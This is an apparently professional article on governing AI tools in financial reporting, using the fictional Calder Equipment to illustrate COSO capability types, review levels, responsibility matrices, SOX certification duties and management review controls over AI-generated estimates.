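COSO sorts AI uses by what the AI does with information. Its examples come from across a business, while the examples in this table come from accounting. The last column shows where each type would usually fall on the scale of authority.

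| COSO capability type | Example in financial reporting | Usual place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading rents and dates from leases | Retrieve |
| Data transformation and integration | Mapping subsidiaries' accounts to the group's accounts | Prepare or act alone |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching receipts to invoices | Prepare or act alone |
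| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Running a reconciliation and assigning the follow-up | Prepare or act alone |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Forecasting a division's cash flows | Draft or recommend |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Flagging unusual journal entries | Recommend, or act alone if it can close alerts |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Summarising a new accounting standard | Retrieve |
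| Human–AI collaboration | Writing a disclosure with a chatbot | Retrieve, draft or recommend |

COSO's types follow data from capture to decision, which helps a company see where an error could enter and what it would affect. In one of COSO's examples, a company used generative AI to combine logistics data from several carriers. One carrier changed its data format, and fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports. Nobody had made a bad judgment, so ranking AI uses by how much authority the AI has wouldn't have helped anyone find the problem. COSO's entry for data transformation would have helped, because it lists dropped values as a risk and recommends reconciling the data before and after it is transformed.

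But the types don't show whether the manager or the AI reached the conclusion. A cash flow forecast falls under "judgment, forecasting and insight generation" whether a manager builds a separate forecast first or copies the AI's figure into the impairment test.

A single use can also involve several types. A tool for drafting revenue memos, for example, extracts clauses, retrieves accounting guidance and proposes a treatment, all through a chat window. If the inventory allows only one type, someone may enter "human–AI collaboration" and overlook the judgment involved in proposing a treatment. KPMG warns that a company that assesses capabilities separately can miss problems in the handoffs between them, and recommends reviewing the whole process. An inventory should therefore list every type that applies, along with the highest step of authority the AI has.

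### Four questions to ask of each use

The first question is whether competent accountants with the same documents could reach different answers. Accountants reading a lease should agree on whether it sets the rent at $10,000 a month, but they could easily disagree about whether the company will renew it in 2031.

The next question is whether a person forms a view before seeing the AI's. The order matters because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. The person also needs to work from the contract or the data, since a view based on the AI's summary isn't independent of the AI. A rough view is enough, such as "growth of 2% to 3%, probably nearer 2%" in an email.

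AI uses also differ in whether someone can check the output against a source, such as a signed lease or a bank statement. A citation in the AI's answer counts only once somebody has opened the document and found the passage. The only real check on a forecast is what happens later, which may be well after the company has published its accounts.

Finally, the company should estimate how large an undetected error could be by adding up every item that the same fault could affect before anyone noticed. COSO also suggests considering how quickly an error could spread and how hard it would be to detect.

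Elggren and colleagues rank uses by their effect on the financial statements, the judgment involved, the level of automation, and the reliability of the inputs and outputs. These factors overlap with the four questions, but they leave out whether anyone forms a view before seeing the AI's output. In Crowe's high-risk tier, a person must review and approve the output before the company uses it, but a manager could do that every month without ever forming a view independently of the AI.

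If nobody forms a view before seeing the AI's conclusion, the company is adopting that conclusion and the use is judgment replacement. This matters much more when accountants could reach different answers. The other answers help set the level of review. In a sample check, a person compares some of the outputs with their sources. In a full check, they compare every output with its sources before it takes effect. For an independent conclusion, a competent person works out an answer from the underlying evidence before comparing it with the AI's.

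### Six cases at an invented company

Calder Equipment, a fictional company, makes machines and sells many of them on credit. Its materiality threshold is $5 million. The table classifies six of its AI uses.

| Use | Class | Plausible error | Review level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of management commentary | Drafting support, if the finance director lists the main points first | Hard to put in dollars | Full check |
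| Revenue recognition memo | Judgment replacement, unless an accountant reads the contract first | $16 million of revenue | Independent conclusion |
| Data extracted from leases | Drafting support | $8 million across 20 leases | Full check of scans and large leases, samples of the rest |
| Recurring accrual | Judgment replacement, but of a small judgment | $400,000 for one supplier | Sample check, with alerts |
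| Goodwill impairment forecast | Judgment replacement, unless a manager sets the assumptions first | $10 million | Independent conclusion |
| Credit loss allowance | Judgment replacement, unless the credit manager estimates losses first | $6 million | Independent conclusion, plus a yearly comparison with actual losses |

Calder's revenue rose by $38 million this year, and an AI tool drafts the explanation for the management commentary. Other companies already do something similar internally. KPMG's conference report *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025) cites Alphabet's controller, Amie Thuener, describing planning teams that use AI to write up the main reasons for variances. An accountant can trace the $38 million to the ledger but can't confirm from it that the cause was "strong demand". If price increases added $50 million and Calder sold fewer machines, the explanation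 could mislead investors even though every number in the draft was right. So before opening the draft, the finance director lists the main causes and any bad news that investors should hear. The reviewer also looks for material that doesn't belong in the draft, such as the unpublished internal forecasts that COSO describes in an AI-drafted shareholder letter.

Thuener also described AI tools that analyse contracts and draft the first accounting memo on revenue recognition. Calder's memo covers attachments that Calder resells for another manufacturer. Customers pay $18 million a year for them, and Calder keeps $2 million. Calder's revenue is $18 million if it controls the attachments before they reach the customer, or $2 million if it only arranges the sale. Its profit is the same either way. Good accountants could disagree about who has control, so one of Calder's accountants reads the contract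 and notes a provisional answer before seeing the memo.

The lease tool reads rents, dates and renewal options from 900 leases. An accountant can check all of these against the signed documents, which is why Elggren and colleagues put data extraction in their low-risk tier. Small errors can still add up. If the tool reads a five-year lease at $10,000 a month as $10,000 a quarter, it misses $400,000 of rent. The same mistake in 20 leases would miss $8 million and understate the lease liability by more than $5 million after discounting. COSO describes a contract tool that was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes, so Calder checks every field in its scanned leases. Judging whether Calder is reasonably certain to renew a lease is a separate task, which the property team does without the tool.

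An accrual records an expense before the invoice arrives. Calder's tool posts accruals for 200 suppliers each month, based on their past invoices. Nobody judges each accrual individually, but each amount is small, and most errors show up within weeks, when the real invoices arrive. In COSO's case "The Vanishing Accrual", a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing and the AI failed to record the monthly expense. The month-end variance analysis caught the error. The company then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the tool's logic at each close. Calder does both, and its controller also compares the total with the previous month's, because the 200 accruals come to $9 million and one fault could affect most of them.

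Goodwill is the amount a company pays for a business above the value of its identifiable net assets. US companies must test it for impairment at least once a year. Calder carries one acquired division at $210 million, including the goodwill. The AI forecasts cash flow of $15 million next year and growth of 3% a year after that. With a discount rate of 10%, a simple formula values the division at $15 million ÷ (10% − 3%), or about $214 million, so Calder records no loss. If growth were 2.5% instead, the value would be $200 million and Calder would have to write off $10 million.

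A reviewer cannot confirm a growth rate by checking it against a document, so a manager who knows the division sets a rate and a range before seeing the AI's estimate. For outputs like this, COSO recommends qualified reviewers, cited sources, a record of any disagreement, a competing model and later comparison with actual results. The reviewer should also check the inputs. In another COSO example, an AI cash flow scenario used outdated payment terms from an old contract.

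Calder's customers owe it $400 million, and the credit loss allowance is its estimate of how much of that they will never pay. The AI's loss rate of 2% gives an allowance of $8 million. At 3.5% the allowance would be $14 million, and the $6 million difference is material. Calder has better evidence for this estimate than for the goodwill, because it can compare predicted losses with actual ones across thousands of customers every year. That record is less helpful if the economy is about to weaken and the data contain no recession. Before looking at the AI's figure, the credit manager therefore estimates how much next year's losses will differ from past losses.

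### When a draft makes the decision

The way a draft frames an issue can settle a decision that is meant to come later. In Mondaq's *Where AI Fits In The Audit Lifecycle*, audit teams at one firm warn that a broad question such as "how do I account for this transaction?" may produce a technically correct answer for the wrong accounting standard. A leading question can be just as risky. If Calder's accountant asks the AI why Calder should report the full $18 million, it will probably argue persuasively for doing so.

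Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose a side letter lets Calder return unsold attachments to the manufacturer, which suggests that Calder never took on much of the risk of owning them. If the memo doesn't mention the letter, a reviewer could check every sentence against the contract and find nothing wrong. AI can also contribute reasoning at several stages of a forecast or risk assessment, EY points out, even when the finished material looks conventional.

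A use can also change from drafting support to judgment replacement while the software and the written procedure stay the same. For example, an accountant might start in January by reading each contract before the AI-drafted memo. By June, after 30 good memos, the accountant might read the memo first and open the contract only if something looks odd.

The best figures on this kind of drift come from programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by roughly 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Growing trust is one possible reason, but the product also improved and users gave it more ambitious tasks.

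Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take an action. As of June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. The gap in rejection rates suggests that people push back more on a plan than on a stream of small approvals, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. Programmers can also often undo a mistake more easily than a company can restate its accounts. Even so, a controller might do more good by challenging the logic behind Calder's 200 accruals than by approving each one separately.

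Because a company can call anything drafting support, the line should depend on what the person actually does, not on the tool's name or the wording of the policy. KPMG's 2024 guide gives two versions of an example in which a bot does much the same comparison of the bank balance with the ledger. In the first, a staff accountant repeats the bot's work and investigates the differences, so the accountant is operating the control. In the second, no staff accountant reviews a reconciliation that falls within a set threshold, so the bot is operating the control.

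A company can't always see what an accountant does, but it can check whether the accountant's provisional answer predates the AI's memo, whether anyone opened the contract, and how often the final position differs from the AI's proposal. Constant agreement proves little by itself, because the AI may be very good or the accountant may have stopped thinking.

A more practical objection is that forming an independent view uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, which is largely true for Calder's memo, forecast and allowance. The company still saves time on writing and calculation, and it can save much more on the leases and accruals, where independent conclusions would add little.

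### What should trigger reclassification

The technical triggers COSO lists for reassessing risk include changes to the model, its training data, the prompts, the sources it searches, its safety filters and its connections to other systems. To reassess the risk in time, a company may need a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of these changes.

Changes in the business can also require a tool to be reclassified. Calder should reclassify the lease tool if staff start asking it which leases the company will renew, and the accrual tool if an acquisition triples the amounts it posts. A sales forecast that marketing produced for its own planning needs a new classification once accountants use it in the goodwill test. A jump in exceptions or corrections is also a reason to review a tool's classification. If Calder then fixes the tool, KPMG advises considering whether the original problem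 was also a control deficiency.

Changes in how people work should also prompt reclassification, although system logs won't show them. Calder should reclassify the revenue memo if the accountant starts reading it before the contract, if the only person who understands the attachments business leaves, or if the close gets two days shorter and staff drop the provisional answer to save time. Each use's named owner could ask about these changes every quarter, before the company certifies its report.

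## Naming who is responsible for each final position

Once a company has sorted its AI uses, it must decide who is responsible for each final position, meaning the accounting treatment, estimate, number or statement that it publishes. US law requires the chief executive and the CFO to certify the whole report but lets the company decide who is responsible for individual figures. Naming "the finance team" is a poor choice because an auditor with a question about a growth rate needs one person to ask.

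### Five roles, and which ones to keep apart

Most AI-assisted figures involve five roles. The names are working terms, and no rule says that a company needs five people to fill them.

| Role | What the person answers for | Keep separate from |
|---|---|---|
| Tool owner | The tool's settings, its users and the decision to switch it off | Reviewer, position owner, certifying officer |
| Preparer | Running the tool with the right documents and instructions | Reviewer |
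| Reviewer | Checking the output against the evidence | Tool owner, preparer |
| Position owner | Deciding what the company will publish and explaining why | Tool owner |
| Certifying officer | Signing for the whole report | Tool owner |

The most important separation of duties is between configuring a tool and approving its accounting results. Suppose Calder's credit manager could do both and was under pressure to report lower losses. The manager could set the tool to ignore invoices more than 180 days overdue, then approve the smaller allowance. The records would show a human approval and nothing unusual. COSO advises companies to separate these duties, and Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, gave CFO Upside the same advice.

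The separation also helps when everyone is honest, because someone who has spent three months tuning a tool is less likely to notice its faults. It is harder to enforce with a chatbot because each preparer's questions slightly affect the answers. One workable approach is to treat the system prompt (the standing instructions for every session) as configuration and to let the reviewer see everything the preparer typed.

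One person can combine other roles more safely. A controller, for example, may review the monthly accruals and also own the total. For a large judgment such as goodwill, a separate reviewer is better because any disagreement with the owner becomes visible. A CFO can also own a position, but then the reviewer has to be willing to contradict their own boss.

Garner Health's four accountants could hardly fill five roles for every figure. A team that small needs at least two people for each final position: one who sets up and runs the tool, and one who has no access to the settings, reviews the result and takes responsibility for it. A second AI agent is a weak substitute for the second person. Irina Berkon, CFO of the blockchain company Metallicus, told CFO Upside that several agents may share the same permissions or vulnerabilities.

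### COSO's ownership principle

The third of COSO's 17 principles concerns structure, authority and responsibility. COSO takes it to mean that each generative AI tool has a named owner who is responsible for its objectives, risks and controls and has the authority to make changes.

One of COSO's cases shows why the owner's authority matters. A legal team found through quarterly monitoring that a vendor's update had made its contract-reading tool less accurate, and it went back to the earlier version within 24 hours. If the owner had needed to ask IT, and IT had needed to ask the vendor, the tool might have misread contracts for weeks.

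COSO also recommends a responsibility matrix for user prompts, system prompts, the data a tool searches and the rules it uses to transform data. The usual format is RACI, which records who is responsible for doing the work, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. Prompts and data sources belong in the matrix because changing either can change a published figure even if nobody edits the ledger. If somebody puts last year's price list in the folder a forecasting tool searches, IT can confirm that the connection works, but it takes someone in finance to notice that the prices are old.

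*When AI Writes the Number* (Sampath, 2026) describes what happens without such a matrix. An auditor asks who is monitoring the accrual tool for declining accuracy. Finance says that is IT's job, IT says it is the vendor's, and no one can give a defensible answer. Sampath, a manager in a Big Four firm's finance transformation practice, wants finance to set the parameters that determine whether an output is materially correct, such as what counts as a reasonable accrual, though IT can still run the infrastructure.

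Sampath also favours joint ownership across finance, IT, internal audit and the people who run the controls. That could bring back the same problem, since four departments can blame each other just as two can. A matrix avoids this if several people can work on an item but only one is accountable for it.

### What the chief executive and CFO certify

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the CFO to each certify that they have reviewed every quarterly and annual report. They must also certify that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that its financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects.

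The officers must use the prescribed wording exactly, according to the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), so a CFO can't add an exception for a goodwill forecast that came from an AI tool. The SEC also reads "fairly presents" as broader than compliance with accounting standards. Fair presentation includes choosing suitable accounting policies and giving investors any further disclosure they need for a materially complete picture. The certification also covers management's commentary, so if Calder's AI-drafted commentary gives the wrong reason for its growth, the officers have certified a misleading explanation.

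In the rest of the certification, the officers accept responsibility for the company's disclosure controls, which are the procedures that get required information to them in time, and report on how well those controls work. They also confirm that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious control deficiencies, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in internal control. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) revised the certification so that officers also take responsibility for ICFR. An officer who knows that nobody has tested the AI tool behind a major estimate therefore has a control question to resolve before signing, even if the estimate turns out to be right.

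Section 906 adds criminal penalties. Both officers must attach to the report a written statement that it fully complies with the Exchange Act's reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so willfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

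Both levels of penalty depend on the officer knowing that the report was wrong. A CFO who signs in good faith, unaware that an AI tool has misread 400 contracts, has not committed this crime. Civil liability is broader. The SEC warned in 2002 that a false section 302 certification could lead to action by the agency and to private lawsuits under the antifraud rules. Courts generally accept recklessness as enough for fraud claims under those rules, so an officer who avoids asking how a figure was produced risks civil liability. In August 2026 the SEC named the head of a new enforcement unit for accounting and financial reporting cases, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

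### Sub-certifications and a reasonable basis to sign

No CFO can check every figure personally. When the SEC introduced the certifications, it estimated that reading a foreign company's annual report and thinking critically about it would add five hours of work. That is enough time to ask good questions but far too little to redo the accounting.

Many companies use sub-certifications, which are internal statements that business unit heads, their finance managers and others sign before the CEO and CFO sign their own certifications. The SEC doesn't require sub-certifications and left each company to design its own process, but it recommended a committee to consider what the company must disclose.

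A sub-certification is more useful when it states specific facts. If the head of Calder's acquired division, its finance manager and the controller all sign that the goodwill figure is accurate "to my knowledge", the CFO may have three signatures that all depend on one AI forecast. It would be better for the division head to confirm that group finance knows about every major customer the division has lost, for the tool owner to list any changes to the forecasting tool since its last test, and for the controller to state the growth rate and the evidence for it. Each unit can also declare any AI tools it used that are missing from the company's inventory. The signatures give the officers evidence but do not relieve them of their legal duty.

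Sampath infers "reasonable basis" from the words about the officer's knowledge in the certification that section 302 prescribes. The phrase itself doesn't appear there. In Sampath's account, the officer's knowledge used to rest on a chain of people who could each explain their judgment, and AI leaves a gap in that chain.

Sampath describes a client whose automated system approved payments that met every threshold, but the payment data were wrong, so the company overpaid some vendors and underpaid others. The control checked each payment against the thresholds but never checked the underlying data. An officer who relied on those approvals would have had little basis for signing.

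CFOs have long certified pension liabilities and derivative values from models they couldn't have explained line by line, so the old chain was less tidy than the argument suggests. But an actuary could explain the pension model, whereas nobody can fully reconstruct why a language model produced 3% growth rather than 2.5%. The officer's basis therefore has to come from tests of the tool and from a person who can defend the number without relying on the tool. If Calder's CFO asks the controller why the forecast assumes 3% and hears "that's what the tool gave us", the CFO has no basis for that figure. The CFO would have a basis, and could check it, if the controller answered that orders have grown about 3% a year for six years and the two biggest customers have just renewed.

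A draft teaching case from the UK's Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB, 2026) describes a fictional listed technology company whose CFO can't explain its AI-generated valuations of intangible assets and refers to the system's complexity and proprietary algorithms. The auditors can trace the inputs to their source but struggle to verify much else. CCAB recommends that the audit committee chair advise against releasing the quarterly figures until management can explain them, with adequate evidence from the auditors or independent experts. The advice makes sense for certification, because a board that can't get an explanation from the CFO has little reason to think the CFO has one.

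### What accountants owe personally

Accountants also have professional duties that apply whoever employs them. Many national bodies base their ethics codes on the one published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants. CCAB's *AI Hub* summarises that code's provisions on technology. Under these provisions, an accountant who intends to use a tool's output in preparing information must exercise professional judgment to decide what steps to take first. Relevant factors include how the employer oversees the tool's design and updates, who controls access to it, and whether the inputs are appropriate.

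Under the code, accountants should also consider whether their position in the organisation lets them get that information. A junior accountant at Calder may have no way to find out when the vendor last changed the model. That is a reason under the code to question relying on the model's output, and an answer such as "IT looks after that" wouldn't resolve the concern. The code also lists automation bias among the biases to watch for, and requires accountants to have the strength of character to stand their ground under pressure.

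CCAB's draft *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (June 2026) applies the code to AI. CCAB reminds accountants that they can delegate a task to an AI agent but remain professionally responsible for the outcome. They should not recklessly associate themselves with outputs they haven't adequately validated. Among the threats to ethical conduct, CCAB lists self-review, such as using a system without independent oversight after helping to design it, and intimidation, such as pressure to meet a deadline with unchecked AI output. If safeguards can't reduce a threat to an acceptable level, the accountant must decline the work or stop doing it.

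The statement still appears to be a draft. CCAB planned to discuss the responses at an online event on 25 September 2026, according to PQ Magazine's *CCAB launches AI Hub*, and there is no sign of a final version as of early December. Its details could change, but the underlying code already binds members of the UK bodies. The code doesn't bind a data scientist who configures a forecasting tool, or a CFO who isn't a member of an accountancy body. A company that relies on professional ethics to keep its AI use honest should check who in the process is subject to the code.

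### Why a vendor can't take over the responsibility

The SEC's chief accountant repeated in December 2026 that management can't pass its reporting responsibility to a technology provider. Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude, speaking from a CFO's point of view, told CFO Upside that "it's still my name on the financial statements, not the AI vendor's." A contract with the vendor can't transfer the duty to keep accurate books and certify the report, because that duty comes from statute and protects investors, who aren't parties to the contract.

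A contract can shift some of the cost of a fault to the vendor. Suppose Calder pays $120,000 a year for its forecasting tool, and a fault in the tool leads to a restatement that costs $3 million in audit and legal fees. If the contract makes the vendor liable for faults but caps the liability at a year's fees, as software contracts often do, Calder recovers $120,000. The company still has to correct its accounts and consider whether it had a material weakness.

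Terms that help Calder control the tool may therefore be worth more than a higher cap. The tool owner needs notice of model changes, the right to stay on the old version while testing the new one, and access to logs. Without those terms, the vendor controls the tool even though Calder has named an owner for it.

### One goodwill impairment, worked through

Calder's impairment test shows how the roles work together. With the AI's forecast of 3% growth, the acquired division is worth just over its $210 million book value, so there is no write-off. In the matrix below, R marks the person who does the work, A the person accountable for it, C someone to consult and I someone to inform.

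| Item | Finance systems manager (tool owner) | Senior accountant (preparer) | Group planning manager (reviewer) | Controller (position owner) | Chief executive and CFO (certifying officers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and system prompt | R, A | I | C | C | – |
| Sales data and contracts the tool searches | R | C | C | A | – |
| User prompts and forecast run | I | R, A | I | I | – |
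| Growth range, set before the forecast | – | – | R, A | I | – |
| Check of the forecast and its inputs | C | C | R, A | I | – |
| Decision on a write-off | – | C | C | R, A | I |
| Certification of the report | – | – | – | C | R, A (each) |

The controller decides which sales data are reliable enough to use but has no login for changing the tool. The reviewer comes from group finance because the division's managers might lose bonuses if Calder writes off goodwill. The reviewer consults those managers about customers and prices because they know the business best, but they don't set the growth rate.

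Before the forecast arrives, the reviewer might write down a range of 2% to 3%, with 2.5% most likely. At 2.5%, Calder would have to write off $10 million. The gap between 2.5% and 3% matters because any rate below about 2.86% produces a loss, and below about 2.68% the loss exceeds Calder's $5 million materiality threshold.

The reviewer and the preparer first check whether they are relying on different facts. For example, the tool may have counted a contract that ended in June. If they still disagree after two working days, the controller decides and writes down why. The reviewer doesn't have to agree and can add a dissent to the file. Under Calder's policy, the dissent goes to the CFO and the chair of the audit committee before anyone certifies the report, because the two growth rates fall on opposite sides of the materiality threshold. The controller can't close the issue by editing the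 reviewer's range, since the reviewer is accountable for that item.

The preparer reports problems with the tool itself to the finance systems manager, who can suspend it without asking the controller. One such problem is a forecast that changes from 3% to 4% overnight with the same inputs. If the manager suspends the tool, the preparer builds the forecast in a spreadsheet.

Each person also has a named deputy who meets the same separation rules, so the finance systems manager can't stand in for the reviewer. If the controller is on leave, the deputy controller makes the decision and signs in their own name, because "approved on behalf of" would let each of them say the other decided. If no competent reviewer is available, the decision is postponed until one is. Section 302 extends the officers' duty to certify to "persons performing similar functions", so an acting CFO has to certify.

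### Blame without control

One objection to naming an owner is that the owner can become a convenient person to blame. A company could buy an AI system that nobody understands, put a controller's name next to its output, and discipline the controller when the output is wrong, while the executives who chose the system and cut the review time avoid responsibility. On this view, a responsibility matrix protects the company and harms the people named in it.

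A matrix that names an owner for each final position is not enough on its own. COSO warns that assigning ownership without capability "invites failure". By capability it mainly means training, but a trained owner can still lack the power to change anything. Ownership is fair only if the owner has authority, time and the right to refuse.

Authority means the tool owner can suspend the tool and the position owner can reject its answer. Neither has to understand how a language model works internally, but the controller has to be able to reach a conclusion on goodwill without the tool. If nobody at Calder can do that, Calder shouldn't use the tool for goodwill.

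A controller who owns 40 positions in a five-day close has an hour for each, assuming eight-hour days with no meetings. If 10 of them need an independent conclusion that takes three hours, those 10 take 30 of the 40 hours. The company can move some positions to other owners, start the work before year-end or lengthen the close. Otherwise, the controller will approve some figures without forming a view.

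The right to refuse is the hardest to secure in practice. Professional ethics may oblige an accountant to stand firm, but that is hard to do if they expect to lose their job for it. The company can make refusing easier by giving owners a direct route to the audit committee and by planning for what happens after a refusal. A US company that can't file its annual report on time can notify the SEC and get 15 more days, which is embarrassing but usually better than publishing a number that its owner won't defend.

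COSO also wants clear consequences for negligent oversight of AI. Those consequences should depend on what the owner did with the authority and time available. A controller who skipped the review deserves a different response from one who reviewed properly but missed an error that a competent person could easily overlook. If Calder punishes both alike, its owners will learn to keep quiet about the errors they find.

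## Carrying out the review

A good reviewer checks the AI tool's inputs and writes down a rough answer before looking at its output. They then compare the output with its sources, check for omissions, and accept, change or reject the output.

### One estimate from start to finish

At Calder Equipment, the invented company whose customers owe it $400 million, the credit manager reviews the AI tool's estimate of the credit loss allowance. The controller is responsible for the final position.

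The manager starts with the inputs. The preparer's file lists $388 million of unpaid invoices, but the ledger shows $400 million, because one subsidiary's export failed. The preparer adds the missing $12 million and runs the tool again. A file can have the right total and the wrong due dates, so the manager also compares some entries with the original invoices. KPMG's 2024 guide describes four points at which data can go wrong: when it enters a tool, during processing, when it leaves the tool, and afterwards, when somebody edits the result. So if the preparer pastes the tool's answer into a spreadsheet, the manager has to review the spreadsheet too.

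Before opening the result, the manager writes down roughly what it should be. Losses have averaged 2% of the money owed, but two large distributors have started paying late, so the manager expects 2.5% to 3%, or $10 million to $12 million. The manager also decides in advance to investigate any result more than $1 million outside that range, because a fair limit is much harder to set after reading a persuasive explanation for the gap.

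The tool's answer is $8.0 million.

| Age of invoices | Amount owed | Loss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due, or up to 30 days late | $340 million | 1% | $3.4 million |
| 31 to 90 days late | $40 million | 4% | $1.6 million |
| More than 90 days late | $20 million | 15% | $3.0 million |
| Total | $400 million | | $8.0 million |

That is $2 million below the bottom of the range, so the manager traces the claims in the tool's memo to company records. The manager finds that balances more than 30 days late did fall during the year, as the memo claims, from $63 million to $60 million. But the claim is misleading because balances more than 90 days late, which have by far the highest loss rate, rose from $12 million to $20 million. The memo also cites a paragraph of an accounting standard, so the manager opens the standard to confirm that the paragraph exists and supports the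 method.

Next, the manager recomputes the table and finds the arithmetic is right. The loss rates are less certain, so the manager changes them one at a time. Raising the middle rate from 4% to 5% adds only $400,000. The 15% rate affects the allowance far more, and it comes from five years in which most late payers were small customers. Raising it to 25% would bring the allowance to $10 million, and raising it to 35% would bring it to $12 million. This rate alone could explain the whole gap between the tool's answer and the manager's range.

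Rereading the memo won't show what it leaves out, so the manager asks the sales team about the oldest balances and learns that a distributor that owes $6 million has asked for six more months to pay. The tool never received the email with this request. US accounting rules call for a separate estimate when one customer's debt has different risks from the others, and the manager expects to lose half of the $6 million.

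The new calculation has $3.0 million for the distributor, $2.1 million for the other $14 million of very late invoices, and $5.0 million for everything else. The controller changes the allowance to $10.1 million, and the preparer corrects the note and the commentary that used the old figure.

If the distributors had already caught up on their payments, the tool might have been right and the manager wrong. The range is only a reason to investigate, and the manager shouldn't defend it out of pride. Splitting the difference at $9 million would be worse than choosing either figure, because no evidence supports $9 million. The controller should reject the output if nobody can establish where the loss rates came from, or if the tool produces very different results from the same data. The preparer would then build the estimate without the tool.

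### What makes a management review control effective

The credit manager's work is a management review control, in which a manager examines information such as an estimate or reconciliation to detect errors. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit standard on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), applies to auditors rather than companies. But Calder's auditor will use it to judge Calder's reviews, so Calder has good reason to design them with the standard in mind.

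The detailed criteria are in a staff alert, the PCAOB's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013). The staff wrote it after inspectors found that in 46 of 309 audits the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on ICFR. Poor testing of management review controls was a frequent failing. The alert created no new rules and is much older than generative AI, but the concern remains. The US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has urged the PCAOB to focus on management review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*. Grant Thornton's *Management review controls* (2025) explains that these controls are difficult partly because companies often use them in complex areas where a material misstatement is already more likely.

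KPMG compares a person's review of AI output to a manager's review of a preparer's work, which suggests that the same criteria apply to both. The comparison works only if someone still does the preparer's checking. In KPMG's example, generative AI drafts the note on property, plant and equipment, and a staff accountant independently verifies the draft before the accounting manager sees it. The manager's review doesn't change. If the company dropped the staff accountant's check, the manager would be the first person to test the draft, in a review meant to catch a colleague's occasional mistakes.

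#### Precision

Precision is the size of the smallest error that a review can reliably detect. If the credit manager investigated only differences above $4.5 million, just under Calder's materiality threshold, two errors of $4 million could go undetected and add up to a material misstatement. A limit of $1 million makes it less likely that undetected errors will combine with errors elsewhere in the accounts to exceed the threshold.

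The PCAOB staff list several other factors that affect precision. Comparing detailed figures is usually more precise than comparing totals, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total. A review performed routinely is usually more precise than an occasional one. The review also has to address the right kind of error. In the staff's example, a control over the recorded amounts of customers' debts might not detect that the company has overvalued the late ones. Similarly, matching every invoice to Calder's ledger would not have shown that the distributor was struggling.

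The staff also distinguish between a procedure that detects misstatements and one that only identifies and explains differences. AI makes it tempting to settle for an explanation. If the manager asks the tool why the allowance is so low, it will almost certainly give a reason, but the manager still won't know whether $8.0 million is correct.

For complex or unpredictable accounts, the staff warn that comparisons with budgets or forecasts may not be precise enough and that a company may need a combination of controls. An accountant can predict a fixed rent almost to the dollar, but not a division's cash flow in five years. For Calder's goodwill forecast, the controls could be checking the sales data, comparing the forecast with the reviewer's own growth range and comparing old forecasts with actual results.

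A less precise review can still serve as a backup when another control fails. According to KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a compensating control can be less precise than the one that failed, but it should be precise enough to catch a material misstatement.

#### Competence and authority

Under AS 2201, auditors consider whether the person who performs a control has the competence and authority to perform it effectively. For AI output, competence means knowing the accounting, the business and the tool's usual faults. Calder's credit manager knew to ask about the distributors, which a specialist in writing prompts probably wouldn't have done.

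The PCAOB lists changes in key personnel as a factor in a control's risk, so a company should reassess a review when an experienced reviewer leaves. At smaller companies, auditors may consider the combined competence of staff and outside helpers. A company with four accountants could therefore hire a valuation specialist to help review an AI-prepared valuation.

A reviewer's authority is easiest to judge on the last day of the close, when everyone else is waiting to finish. The reviewer has authority if they can still demand a missing contract or hold back an entry.

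#### Criteria for investigation

The PCAOB staff describe a company with four branches. Each branch controller compares the branch's expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, investigates any difference above a threshold set by the CFO, and then discusses the results with the CFO. One advantage is that the controllers, who would have to do any extra investigating, don't choose the threshold.

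A dollar threshold is of little use for reviewing text, so Calder could instead require its reviewers to investigate any claim without a source, any source that contradicts the draft, and any change in the wording of an accounting policy. Without rules like these, a reviewer short of time can dismiss an odd sentence as a matter of style.

#### Reliable underlying data

If a review uses a report from a computer system, the PCAOB staff expect auditors to test both the review and the controls over the report's completeness and accuracy. This testing can include the logic of the query that extracted the data. Elggren and colleagues argue that with AI, the company also has to consider the relevance and reliability of the model version and configuration that produced the information.

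The risk of missing errors is greatest when the AI selects what the reviewer sees. Suppose a tool reads 400 leases and flags the 30 with the lowest confidence scores. Even a perfect check of those 30 would miss any serious errors in the other 370, so someone also has to test a sample of those.

Reviewers also need to check the source documents. When a company gives its auditor electronic information that came from outside the company, such as a landlord's scanned lease, the PCAOB expects the auditor to consider how the company received, maintained and processed it. Calder should know where each scan came from and whether it includes every page.

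In AS 2201, the PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided the IT controls around it work. That makes sense for software that gives the same answer every time, but KPMG's 2024 guide says AI systems with probabilistic outputs often need more human involvement. A company shouldn't claim that a control using a language model carries less risk just because the model is software.

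### COSO's minimum controls and metrics

Appendix B of COSO's guidance has a profile of each of its eight capability types. Three of them cover most of the AI outputs that call for judgment or careful reading.

| Capability | Main controls | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
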